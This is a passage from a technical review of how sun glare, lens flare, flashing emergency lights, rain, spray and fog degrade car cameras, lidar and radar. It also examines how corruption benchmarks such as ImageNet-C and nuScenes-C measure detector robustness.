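The method's weakness is that an evenly lit chart resembles an overcast sky more than a low sun. Wueller, who describes a draft of the standard, added a ring of LEDs just outside the camera's view and got significantly different results from the same lens. He concludes that the standard does not characterize a camera well enough. Another approach, which Knappen recommends, is to shine a small, bright lamp at the camera from one direction after another. This shows the ghosts and streaks at each angle but produces many images, and Wueller knows of no proposal for combining them into a single number for real scenes. The IEEE,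 an engineering association, also covers flare in P2020, its project on image quality for car cameras.

Wueller advises cleaning the lens carefully before measuring flare because dirt affects the result so much. Laboratory figures therefore describe a clean lens, and the same camera may produce several times as much flare after a week on winter roads.

### Objects that disappear in the glare

Low sun is a hazard for human drivers too. A US Department of Transportation report attributes as many as 9,000 crashes a year to glare, according to Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*. They filmed about 40 hours of driving around Orlando, Florida, and picked out 2,157 images of traffic signs in sun glare. Then they trained seven types of detector in three ways and tested them on glare images:

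| Training images | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| An existing set of US signs without strong glare | 19.4 |
| Glare images | 39.6 |
| Both | 45.3 |

(The text of the paper gives 42.3 for the last row, but the seven scores average 45.3.)

The table does not show how much glare lowers a detector's score, because it compares sets of training images rather than the same signs with and without glare. The detectors trained on glare images also had the advantage of being tested on familiar roads and dashcams. About half the sign types appeared in only one video, so their training and test frames came from the same video.

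Other flaws affect all three rows. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, points out that the glare in these images is mostly in the sky and that only one sign per image is labelled, although many images show several. The scores are probably too low, because correctly detecting an unlabelled sign counts as a false detection. The images may also be a poor test of how well a detector finds signs with the sun directly behind them.

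Less data is available for traffic lights. In a few night images that Alam and colleagues selected, a detector found the only traffic light with a confidence of 0.77 despite the glare. It missed a street sign, but found it with a confidence of 0.375 after they reduced the glare in software.

In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared about 100,000 pairs of images of the same street scenes. One image in each pair came from an ordinary colour camera and the other from a short-wave infrared camera, which records wavelengths slightly too long for the human eye. The researchers labelled every object visible in either image. In scenes with glare on the windshield, a detector found 33% of the labelled objects in the colour images and 72% in the infrared ones. Its precision on the colour images was still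 0.87, so most of the boxes it drew were correct.

Mehra and colleagues chose these scenes because infrared did better in them, so the 33% shows how badly glare can affect a colour image, not how often it does. Over all the images, the colour camera did as well as infrared or better. They also followed two cars through a tunnel for about 200 frames. At the dark entrance, the detector briefly did better with the colour camera. Near the exit, glare saturated the colour image and detections fell sharply, but they held fairly steady with infrared. Outside the tunnel, the two cameras performed equally well again.

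Where the glare falls matters as much as its strength. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a model that plans a car's path directly from camera images. It added artificial glare to 688 scenes that each contained a hazard, such as another road user, and counted how often the planned path led to a collision:

| Images | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Clean, second run | 16.0% |
| Moderate glare away from the hazard | 15.7% |
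| Moderate glare on the hazard | 19.9% |
| Severe glare on the hazard | 20.9% |

Moderate glare away from the hazard did not change the collision rate by more than the variation between runs. The same glare on the hazard caused about four more collisions per 100 scenes. An average over images with glare anywhere would therefore understate the danger of glare on the hazard. Severe glare that appeared suddenly raised the collision rate only to 16.6%, perhaps because the model could still use earlier, clean frames.

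Flare can also make a detector mislabel an object. *FlareX* (2025) shows examples of a detector missing bicycles and motorcycles behind flare, and of it labelling bicycles as motorcycles until software removed the flare. The examples are a handful of pictures, with no error rate.

### Objects that are not there

Stray light can also add shapes to the image. A ghost has definite edges and moves across the image as the car turns, so a detector might mistake it for an object. The best measurements of false objects come from indoor-style navigation, where a robot uses a depth camera to map free and blocked space. Glare corrupts the depth readings, so the robot marks obstacles where the floor is empty.

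*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested a robot's navigation at three levels of glare. With the standard method of combining depth readings, the rate of false obstacles rose from 0.9% at the lowest level to 16.8% and then 43.2%. Emergency stops increased from about one per 80 metres to nearly seven per 10 metres, and the success rate for trips fell from 100% to 81.5% and then 28.6%. A method that gives less weight to unreliable readings kept the success rate at 91.4% in the worst glare. False obstacles rarely make the robot collide with anything, but they often keep it from reaching its destination. On a motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop would be dangerous.

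### Flashing lights and unstable confidence

The emergency lights on a police car or ambulance flash, so the flare they cause changes from frame to frame. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects detectors. The study followed 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause of those crashes, but the researchers wanted to find out whether the lights could also have affected the software.

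The researchers first used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to record a white Honda Civic with a red and blue light bar on its roof. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then ran four widely used detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. The confidence score for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The flare had changed the colours and brightness of the car's body in the image.

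Feldman and colleagues repeated the recording with a smartphone and six driver-assistance cameras besides the Tesla's. One came from a second, unnamed car manufacturer and the other five from off-the-shelf units with functions such as lane-departure warning. The scores fluctuated with every camera, including the smartphone's, though by different amounts.

To test whether the flashing caused the swings, they broke the scores down into their frequencies. The scores from all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second when the lights were on and none when they were off. A light sensor pointed at the same lamp in a laboratory showed a peak at about the same frequency. This is strong evidence that the detectors' confidence rises and falls with the lamp's flashing. One cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 21 metres.

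The effect on a detector depends on the light. Feldman and colleagues filmed 14 patterns, seven from a blue light bar and seven from a red and blue one. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN gave the car a score above 0.9 in about 90% of the frames. With the red and blue lights, the score was below 0.4 in about 20% of them. Lowering the threshold would recover the car in those frames but cause more false detections elsewhere.

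Many systems add a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. Feldman and colleagues tried three (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) on the output of Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the lost detections.

The swings were wider in darkness. From five metres away, the lowest score for a grey Ford Fiesta with flashing lights was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Slower shutter speeds also widened the swings, but the frame rate and the colour of the lights made no difference. The average score was highest at 10 metres. Closer up, the lights saturated much of the image, and at 30 metres the car covered less than 1% of the frame and disappeared behind the flare.

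Feldman and colleagues then tested four networks that remove flare from photographs, using night-time videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube. The table shows the average confidence for the cars, with the processing time on one type of graphics card:

| Processing before detection | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | none |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms |
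| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms |
| Their own remedy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 5 ms |

None of the four noticeably improved the scores, and several lowered them. Three were also too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for all the processing on each frame.

The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, starts with a small network that removes the traces of flashing lights from the frame. The cleaned frame goes to a copy of the detector, retrained on BDD100K street images with artificial red or blue lights added to about 27,500 night scenes. The original detector still runs on the untouched frame, and a final step combines the two results, so the system keeps every detection the original would have made on its own.

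Faster R-CNN improved mostly through retraining, scoring 0.80 with retraining alone and 0.63 with cleaning alone. YOLOv3 needed both retraining and cleaning. With both, its scores varied over a range of 0.23 instead of 0.69, and all were above 0.5. SSD improved only from 0.49 to 0.56. None of the measures counts false detections, so the retrained detectors may also give higher scores to things that are not cars.

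Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector or to footage of the crashes, and they note that their results may not carry over. They also could not explain why the cars' radar did not prevent the collisions. When they sent their findings to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, it replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

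## Rain: streaks, drops on the glass, spray and wet roads

When a camera films in rain, falling drops blur into streaks and scatter light, drops on the glass bend it, other vehicles throw up spray, and the wet road reflects lamps. Weather services usually describe rain by its rate, the depth of water that falls in an hour. The rate predicts the effects in the air fairly well, but not the effects on the glass.

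### Falling drops

A drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it moves while the camera collects light and appears as a streak. The length of the streak in the air is the drop's speed relative to the car times the exposure time. The table assumes an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a drop 5 m ahead of the camera and 1 m to the side. At that distance, an object 1 m wide is assumed to cover 400 pixels.

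| | Parked car | Car at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed | 6.5 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Streak length in the air | 6.5 cm | 28.5 cm |
| Streak length in the image | 26 pixels | 36 pixels |

Relative to a car moving at 27.8 m/s, a drop falling at 6.5 m/s moves at √(27.8² + 6.5²), or 28.5 m/s, because the two motions are at right angles. This makes the streak longer, but mostly towards the camera, so in the image it grows by only 10 pixels and slants outwards. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) computes the start and end points of streaks in a similar way to add realistic rain to clean images.

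A falling drop acts as a spherical lens with a field of view of about 165°. Even in front of a dark wall, it refracts some light from the sky toward the camera, so it usually looks brighter than its background, according to *A Survey on Rain Removal from Video and Single Image* (2019). But it passes any one point in about 0.3 milliseconds, or 3% of a 10-millisecond exposure. If the drop is five times as bright as the wall, the streak is only about 12% brighter than the wall, and less than a pixel wide. A shorter exposure produces shorter but more visible streaks.

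Farther away, the drops are too small to see one by one, but together they scatter light out of its path. The light that survives a distance d is

I = I₀ · exp(−b·d)

where b is the share of light lost per metre. Meteorologists state visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light is left. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, b is about 3 divided by the visibility. If very heavy rain cuts visibility to 1,000 m, b is 0.003 per metre. An object 100 m away then sends exp(−0.3), or 74%, of its light to the camera, and one at 20 m sends 94%. The drops also scatter daylight into the camera, so distant objects fade towards grey. For nearby objects, the loss is small.

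### Drops on the glass

A drop on the windshield can stay in place for many frames. It acts as a strongly curved lens, so the pixels behind it receive a squeezed, wide-angle view of the whole scene. That view is also blurred because the camera focuses on distant objects.

Suppose a drop 4 mm wide sits on the glass 6 cm in front of a lens with a 3 mm opening. In the camera described above, it completely replaces a patch of the scene about 33 pixels wide and partly mixes with a patch about 230 pixels wide. A car 50 m away is 72 pixels wide. *Effect of Adherent Rain on Vision-Based Object Detection Algorithms* reports that such drops also change the brightness and colour of the image. Its clean reference images are frames taken just after the wiper passed, so they show nearly the same scene without the drops.

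Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, separated the two effects outdoors. From January 2022 to March 2024 they pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets up to 250 m away in Cardington, UK. Five instruments around the site counted raindrops and measured their size and speed. The researchers assessed the camera by photographing a sharp black-and-white edge and calculating how fine a pattern could be before it lost half its contrast.

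On 20 October 2022 it rained twice. The first rain peaked at 112 mm/h, and the camera's resolution fell as the rain rate rose. The second stayed below 7 mm/h for several hours. Resolution held steady for about the first half hour, then fluctuated widely as drops formed on the window of the camera's housing. At times it was worse than in the heavy rain.

The comparison is imperfect because the heaviest rain fell around sunrise, so darkness also hid the target. But Smith and colleagues left out images in which drops covered the target, so a wet window does more harm than they measured. The camera also stood still, whereas on a moving car wind and wipers change how drops collect and clear. Still, a vehicle that relied on a rain-rate limit alone could keep using its camera in drizzle when the window was already covered in drops.

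### Spray and wet roads

Tyres lift water off the road and break it into fine drops, which hang in the air at the height of the cameras on following vehicles. The same amount of water blocks more light as fine drops than as large ones. Halving the drops' diameter makes eight times as many drops, each with a quarter of the cross-section, so together they block twice the area.

Voxel51's *SemanticSpray++* describes recordings made to study spray. On a closed airstrip, a test car followed a small car or a large van at a distance of 20 or 30 m, at speeds from 50 to 130 km/h. The recordings contain wet ground but no falling rain, as Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) note in *REHEARSE-3D*, so spray can affect a sensor even when no rain is falling.

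A dry road scatters light in all directions, but a smooth film of water reflects it like a mirror, especially at shallow angles. When an oncoming headlight is 30 m away, the film reflects about two thirds of the light that hits it at the angle needed to reach the camera, so a second headlight appears below the first in the image. Light from the car's own headlights mostly reflects forwards, away from its camera, so the road and its markings look darker.

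### Lidar in rain

A lidar pulse crosses the rain twice, on its way out and back, so the share of its light that survives is exp(−2bd). With b at 0.003, a target at 100 m returns 55% as much light as it would in dry air. Because the echo also weakens with the square of the distance, a lidar that could just detect a target at 100 m in dry air would detect it only up to about 79 m in this rain. The formula probably overstates the loss somewhat because, as Smith and colleagues point out, raindrops deflect much of the light only slightly.

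A drop close to the sensor can also return enough light to register as a solid point. To count such points, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, recorded natural rain for six months on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany. They used three lidars under a small roof that kept most of the water off their covers. The air above the sensors was empty, so any point detected there within 30 m was false. They analysed the effects of direct sun separately. They also placed three boards at 50, 58 and 66 m.

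| Lidar | Beams with a false point, highest typical share | Distance of most false points | Boards no longer detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blickfeld Cube 1 | over 20% | 3 to 14 m | 66 m board, at about 70 mm/h |
| Ouster OS1 | similar to Velodyne | within 2.5 m | 66 m board, at about 70 mm/h |
| Velodyne VLP16 | 0.15% | 0.5 to 18 m | all three, at about 50 mm/h |

In the region Linnhoff and colleagues examined, the Blickfeld returned over 1,100 false points per scan at its worst, and the Velodyne typically returned about four. Since all three lidars work on the same principle at similar wavelengths, they attribute the differences to each maker's signal processing. A lidar that accepts weak echoes will detect more dark objects but also more raindrops. Detections of the boards began to fall at about 10 mm/h of rain.

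Raisuddin and colleagues recorded lidar data behind sprinklers set to 10, 25 and 50 mm/h and labelled every point, so that others could train filters to remove the false points caused by rain. Raindrops produced more points than the cars, bicycles or pedestrians in the scene.

The water on surfaces has less predictable effects. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* lists water layers on the sensor's cover and changes in the reflectivity of wet targets among the causes of degradation. A wet road can reflect the beam forwards, so the lidar receives few points from the road. In *Performance of Mobile LiDAR in Real Road Driving Conditions*, a target's material did not affect the number of points in rain of up to 30 mm/h, but it did from 40 mm/h. At Cardington, a highly reflective target returned more echoes during the heavy rain, but they were weaker, and Smith and colleagues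 suspect that its wet surface scattered the light differently. The number of points on an object is therefore an unreliable sign of how much the rain has weakened the signal.

### Radar in rain

Fine spray, like fog, hardly affects radar because its droplets are much smaller than the 4 mm wavelength. Large raindrops are nearly that wide, so they absorb and scatter the waves. In the October rain at Cardington, the echo from a target at 175 m lost 0.157 decibels (dB) for every millimetre per hour of rainfall. (A 10 dB loss cuts the power to a tenth.) At 40 mm/h the loss is 6.3 dB, which leaves about a quarter of the power. Near the peak of the storm, which included some hail, the loss reached 20 dB and the target almost disappeared.

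Per metre travelled, radar does not do much better than visible light in heavy rain. It keeps more of its range because its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so moving a little closer to the target makes up for a large loss of signal. If 175 m was the radar's limit in dry air, the measured slope gives a limit of about 133 m in rain of 40 mm/h, or 24% less. Radar also doesn't form a focused image that drops on its cover could distort, although a film of water there still absorbs some of the signal.

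At short range, the radar loss is hard to notice. *RainSense* (Xia, 2025) reports 728 ten-second recordings of a dummy target, 583 of them in natural rain. In the heaviest rain, camera images were blurred and lidar points were sparse and weak, but the radar signal hardly changed. Rain rates reached 20 mm/h and target distances were 20 and 40 m. Under these conditions, the Cardington slope predicts a loss of less than 1 dB.

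Radar's long wavelength limits the detail it can resolve. The narrowest beam an antenna can form has an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 10 cm antenna that is about 2°, so at 100 m the beam is 4 m wide, and two pedestrians walking side by side can merge into one echo. At Cardington, the radar returned one or a few points per target, while the lidar returned about 1,000 points from each of two targets 37 and 49 m away.

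### Fog and snow

Fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, so a small amount of water blocks a lot of light. In one fog at Cardington, visibility fell to 49 m, at which only 0.2% of an object's light would remain after 100 m. The radar signal also weakened gradually during a different fog, probably because water collected on the targets and the sensor. Linnhoff and colleagues found that the Blickfeld lidar began to return false points when visibility fell below 2,500 m and the Ouster lidar below 800 m, while the Velodyne lidar returned almost none.

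Snow barely affected the boards at the light snowfall rates recorded. But the number of false points at a given snowfall rate differed more than twentyfold between days, perhaps because flakes differ in size and wetness or because snow had stuck to the sensor.

### A test track with artificial rain

Natural rain changes by the minute, so repeatable tests need artificial rain. The Virginia Smart Roads, a test facility in the United States, has rain towers 10 m apart along a stretch of over 200 m. For *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe (2024) drove a car with cameras, lidars and radars towards a vehicle and a dummy pedestrian at the facility. The rain averaged 21 mm/h in some runs and 40 mm/h in others.

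The lidars lost about 1% of their detection range per mm/h of rain. At 40 mm/h, the radars lost about 20% for the vehicle, close to the 24% calculated from the Cardington data, and more for the dummy, which returns a weaker echo. Two ordinary cameras lost at least 60% of their range at 40 mm/h. A camera built for driver assistance lost only 20%, perhaps because of its specialized detection software. If an ordinary camera detects a car at 150 m in the dry, a 60% loss leaves 60 m. Stopping from 80 km/h on a wet road takes about 70 m with moderate braking and a one-second reaction time.

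In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned camera images from this track into a dataset, SensorRainFall, and proposed a measure of detection range. The dataset has about 1,230 images of a red sedan and the dummy, taken from 4 to 250 m away in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night and rainy night under streetlights. People marked the positions of both targets, and the distances came from satellite positioning. The dummy wore a plastic poncho in dry runs too, because the poncho made it easier to see. The paper's main text gives the rain rate as 64 mm/h, but its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h, which matches Cowan and Stowe's measurements. The results do not separate the two rates.

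For each image, Jiang and colleagues take the detector's most confident box with the right label and multiply its confidence by its IoU, the overlap with the true box. This score, y, is high only if the detector is both confident and accurate. They fit a smooth curve to the average score at each distance. Then they use a statistical test to find distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and calculate a standard deviation for each stretch between them. If the scores follow a bell curve, this gives the probability that the score at distance x exceeds a required value. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which that probability is high enough:

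PCD = max { x : P(y > y_min) > p_min }

Suppose two detectors both average a score of 0.62 at 60 m, and the required score is 0.5. A frame exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.79 if the standard deviation is 0.15, and with probability 0.99 if it is 0.05. If the required probability is 0.9, only the detector with the smaller standard deviation passes at 60 m. At a required probability of 0.5, which Jiang and colleagues use in some of their illustrations, the standard deviation makes no difference.

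PCD is the greatest distance at which the detector passes, so a detector could fail at 40 m, recover at 60 m and still get a PCD of 60 m. An engineer who wants a safe range needs the shortest distance at which the detector fails.

Averaging the PCD over many pairs of thresholds gives the average PCD, or aPCD. It includes very strict requirements, so it is useful for comparing detectors but is not the distance at which a particular car would find an object. The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives these values, in metres, for detecting the sedan:

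| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Average | 80.4 | 61.0 | 23.2 | 28.5 |

By day, rain cut the average by 24%, but the loss ranged from 7% for Grounding DINO and DyHead to 45% for Deformable DETR, the best detector in clear weather. Deformable DETR still drew a correct box in many rainy images. Its F1, calculated without a confidence threshold, fell only from 0.97 to 0.74, while its average score halved from 0.49 to 0.25. A car with a fixed threshold would discard many of those correct boxes.

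The night results look worse, but the dataset has no night data in clear weather, so the effect of rain can't be separated from that of darkness.

The five detectors averaged 22 m for the pedestrian on the clear day and 19 m on the rainy one, though GLIP improved from 27 to 35 m. Each condition has only a few hundred images of the same two targets, so differences of a few metres mean little. Five segmentation models, which mark an object's exact outline, scored zero for the pedestrian on the rainy night, even close up. The detectors found most of the nearby pedestrians then, so the reference outlines may be faulty.

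The aPCD and the usual metrics agreed in 11 of 16 comparisons. But on the rainy night, DyHead had the better AP and F1 for the sedan, while GLIP had the longer aPCD because its scores were higher and steadier. The aPCD depends less on the mix of distances in the images. The rainy-day images of the pedestrian were taken from 153 m away on average and the clear-day ones from 108 m. This difference distorts a comparison of AP but matters less for a curve fitted against distance.

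### How closely sprinklers imitate rain

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, collected measurements showing that test facilities often miss their stated rain rate. At a German outdoor track, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At another facility, the researchers kept the setting fixed and measured the rain at 45 points under three nozzles. The average rate along parallel paths in an area 2.4 m wide ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h.

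They also compared the sprinklers' drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. The sprinklers produced too many small, slow drops. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in drop size and speed, the two paths they judged best scored 0.43 and 0.46.

At a given rain rate, smaller drops block more light, because the total area that blocks light is inversely proportional to the drops' diameter times their speed. Rain made only of 1 mm drops, which fall at about 4 m/s, blocks about three times as much light as rain made only of 2 mm drops at the same rate. A sprinkler that makes smaller drops than natural rain can therefore weaken lidar and camera signals more at the same rain rate. Drop size may also explain some contradictory lidar results. In one chamber test that Xia and colleagues cite, the number of points on a target fell as the rain rate rose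 but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, where the operators had changed the nozzles.

Natural rain is also much lighter on average than the rain in these tests. In two years at Cardington, 1,428 mm fell in 1,062 hours, an average of 1.3 mm/h. At that rate, falling rain barely dims the view, and most of the harm to a camera's image comes from drops on its window and spray from the road.

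## Tests that degrade clean data on purpose

A comparison of dry and rainy recordings usually mixes the effect of the rain with differences in traffic. Software can isolate the effect of rain by adding simulated rain to the dry recording. The boxes that people drew on the clean images still fit the altered ones, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. It is less clear how well the result predicts performance in real rain.

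### How the test works

The researcher starts with a labelled test set and a trained model, whose weights stay fixed throughout. A program applies one corruption, such as fog or blur, to every image at a chosen severity. The researcher scores the model on this altered copy, then repeats the test for each remaining combination of corruption and severity.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C. They altered ImageNet's validation images with 15 corruptions from four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five severities, which makes 75 altered copies. To summarise a model's results on corruption c, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

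CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + … + A_5,c)

E_s,c is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's error puts hard corruptions such as fog on the same scale as mild ones such as a change in brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100%.

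ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on the corrupted images. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first to compare how much accuracy the models lose to corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105% on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. Several years of better designs had made networks more accurate but had not reduced this loss. Some larger networks did improve on both measures, and the biggest one tested, ResNeXt-101, had a relative score of 80%.

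*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* uses a simpler summary for detectors, the ratio of the corrupted score to the clean one:

ratio = (mean AP over all corruptions and severities) / (AP on clean images)

When images were deliberately degraded, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean-image score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, and 50% on COCO. It kept only 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

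### When the two measures disagree

The same paper compares three versions of Faster R-CNN trained on COCO: one on the ordinary photographs, one on copies repainted with the textures of paintings, and one on both. The last column below is a corruption error calculated from the average scores, with the detector trained on ordinary photographs as the baseline instead of AlexNet. For the detector trained only on repainted copies, it is (100 − 14.1) / (100 − 18.2), or 105%.

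| Training images | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Ratio (higher is better) | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 100% |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 66% | 105% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 59% | 97% |

The detector trained on repainted images ranks first by the ratio and last by the corruption error. It loses the smallest share of its score on corrupted images, mostly because its clean score is so low. The ordinary detector is the better choice for a car because it finds more objects, scoring four points higher on corrupted images.

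The ratio of corrupted to clean AP can rise even when the loss stays the same. When the researchers gave Faster R-CNN a larger network, its clean AP rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted AP from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points, but the ratio rose from 50% to 57%. Buyers therefore need more than the ratio, and the safest practice is for papers to report it alongside the clean and corrupted scores.

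### The suites for driving

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for detectors that draw 3D boxes from lidar, cameras or both. Four are weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), ten are sensor faults such as noise or missing points, three come from motion, eight change the objects themselves, and two misalign the lidar and the camera. For lidar, they simulated rain, snow and fog with physical models of how laser light scatters. For cameras, they used image effects like those in ImageNet-C.

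In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues altered only lidar data. Their eight corruptions are fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a switch to a sparser lidar. They tested segmentation models as well as detectors.

Neither suite simulates flare inside a lens. DRIVE-C, which Aher published in May 2026, includes corruptions for glare and flare, rain, and drops or dirt on the lens.

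| Suite | Clean data | Corruptions | Severities | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C (Dong) | 3,769 KITTI frames | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| nuScenes-C (Dong) | about 6,000 nuScenes frames | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Waymo-C (Dong) | 202 Waymo scenes | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| Robo3D | validation sets of four driving datasets | 8 | 3 | 34 |
| DRIVE-C | 10 video clips of about 4 seconds | 12 | 5 | no detectors |

KITTI-C has only 24 corruptions because KITTI lacks the data needed for the other three. Robo3D's altered versions of KITTI and nuScenes are also called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so scores under those names may come from different tests.

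DRIVE-C is the smallest suite. Aher recorded its clips in Michigan on two days in April 2026, in sunny, cloudy and night conditions. Every altered frame aligns pixel for pixel with a clean one. The clips have no labelled boxes, but a researcher could run a detector on the clean clip and count how many boxes disappear in the altered one. Aher instead tested a network that estimates camera health from the video. Its estimates correlated only weakly (0.34) with the reference values. A formula derives those values from the type and severity of the corruption rather than from any detector's performance.

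Other suites use the same recipe for missing sensors (RoboBEV and MSC-Bench) and for models that answer questions about driving scenes (DriveBench).

### Which conditions cost most

The table shows mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels, for the best lidar detector, the best camera detector and the best fusion model in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
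|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| Part of the lidar's view blocked | 20.8 | does not apply | 27.2 |
| Faulty motion compensation | 11.0 | does not apply | 27.6 |
| Average of all that apply | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

The most damaging fault was in motion compensation. The lidar takes a twentieth of a second to complete a turn, and a car at 100 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, so software has to shift the points to where they would have been if the lidar had recorded them all at once. Small random errors in the car's estimated position and direction smear the whole scan, and they cut CenterPoint's score by more than four fifths.

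Blocking the lidar's view was nearly as harmful. BEVFusion scored 27.2 in that test even though its cameras still worked perfectly, well below the 41.7 that BEVFormer scores with clean cameras alone. The fusion model had learned to depend on lidar and used the images poorly without it.

The averages, in which fusion appears to be the most robust design, may overstate its advantage. BEVFusion's average includes 17 corruptions that harm only one of its two sensors, which is when a second sensor helps most. In the four weather conditions, which affect both sensors, BEVFusion lost 10% of its clean score and CenterPoint lost 11%. On KITTI-C, fusion did clearly worse than lidar alone in bad weather. The best fusion model there, Focals Conv, lost 41% of its score, against 22% for PV-RCNN, the best lidar detector.

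Simulated weather generally reduced accuracy far more on KITTI-C than on nuScenes-C. Rain cut Focals Conv's AP from 85.9 to 41.3 on KITTI-C but barely changed BEVFusion's on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that the nuScenes detectors had learned to handle rain from their training data, whereas KITTI was recorded entirely in dry weather. The scoring rules may also contribute. KITTI counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, while nuScenes, at its most lenient setting, accepts a box whose centre is up to 4 metres off, so slightly misplaced boxes lower the score more on KITTI.

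The detectors that lost least used lidar. Among the camera detectors, those that combined several views lost 45 to 46% of their score, while those that worked from single images lost 54 to 57%. The two lidar detectors that did worst on KITTI-C, 3DSSD and PointPillars, were both designed for speed. Detectors that scored high on clean data usually also scored high on corrupted data.

Robo3D's results appear to contradict this last point, but both can hold because one concerns the score on corrupted data and the other the share of the clean score that a model keeps. Its more accurate models scored higher on corrupted data, but the share they kept stayed flat or even fell as accuracy rose. Robo3D also found that models that sort the points into small 3D cells were more robust than models that flatten the scan into an image. Detectors trained on the dense scans of KITTI and Waymo degraded more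 under snow and motion blur than those trained on the sparser scans of nuScenes.

### How realistic the corruptions are

Simulated sunlight did not lower BEVFormer's score, which was 41.68 compared with 41.65 on clean images. This is hard to reconcile with the glare scenes Mehra and colleagues selected, where a detector found only a third of the labelled objects in colour images. Those scenes were unusually bad, but a corruption called strong sunlight should still make camera-based detection somewhat worse.

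Adding flare to a finished image is difficult partly because the sun saturates its pixels, so the program has to estimate how bright the sun was. The program's developers also have to choose which effects to include. DRIVE-C's description mentions bright areas that spread into their surroundings but not ghosts caused by reflections between lens surfaces.

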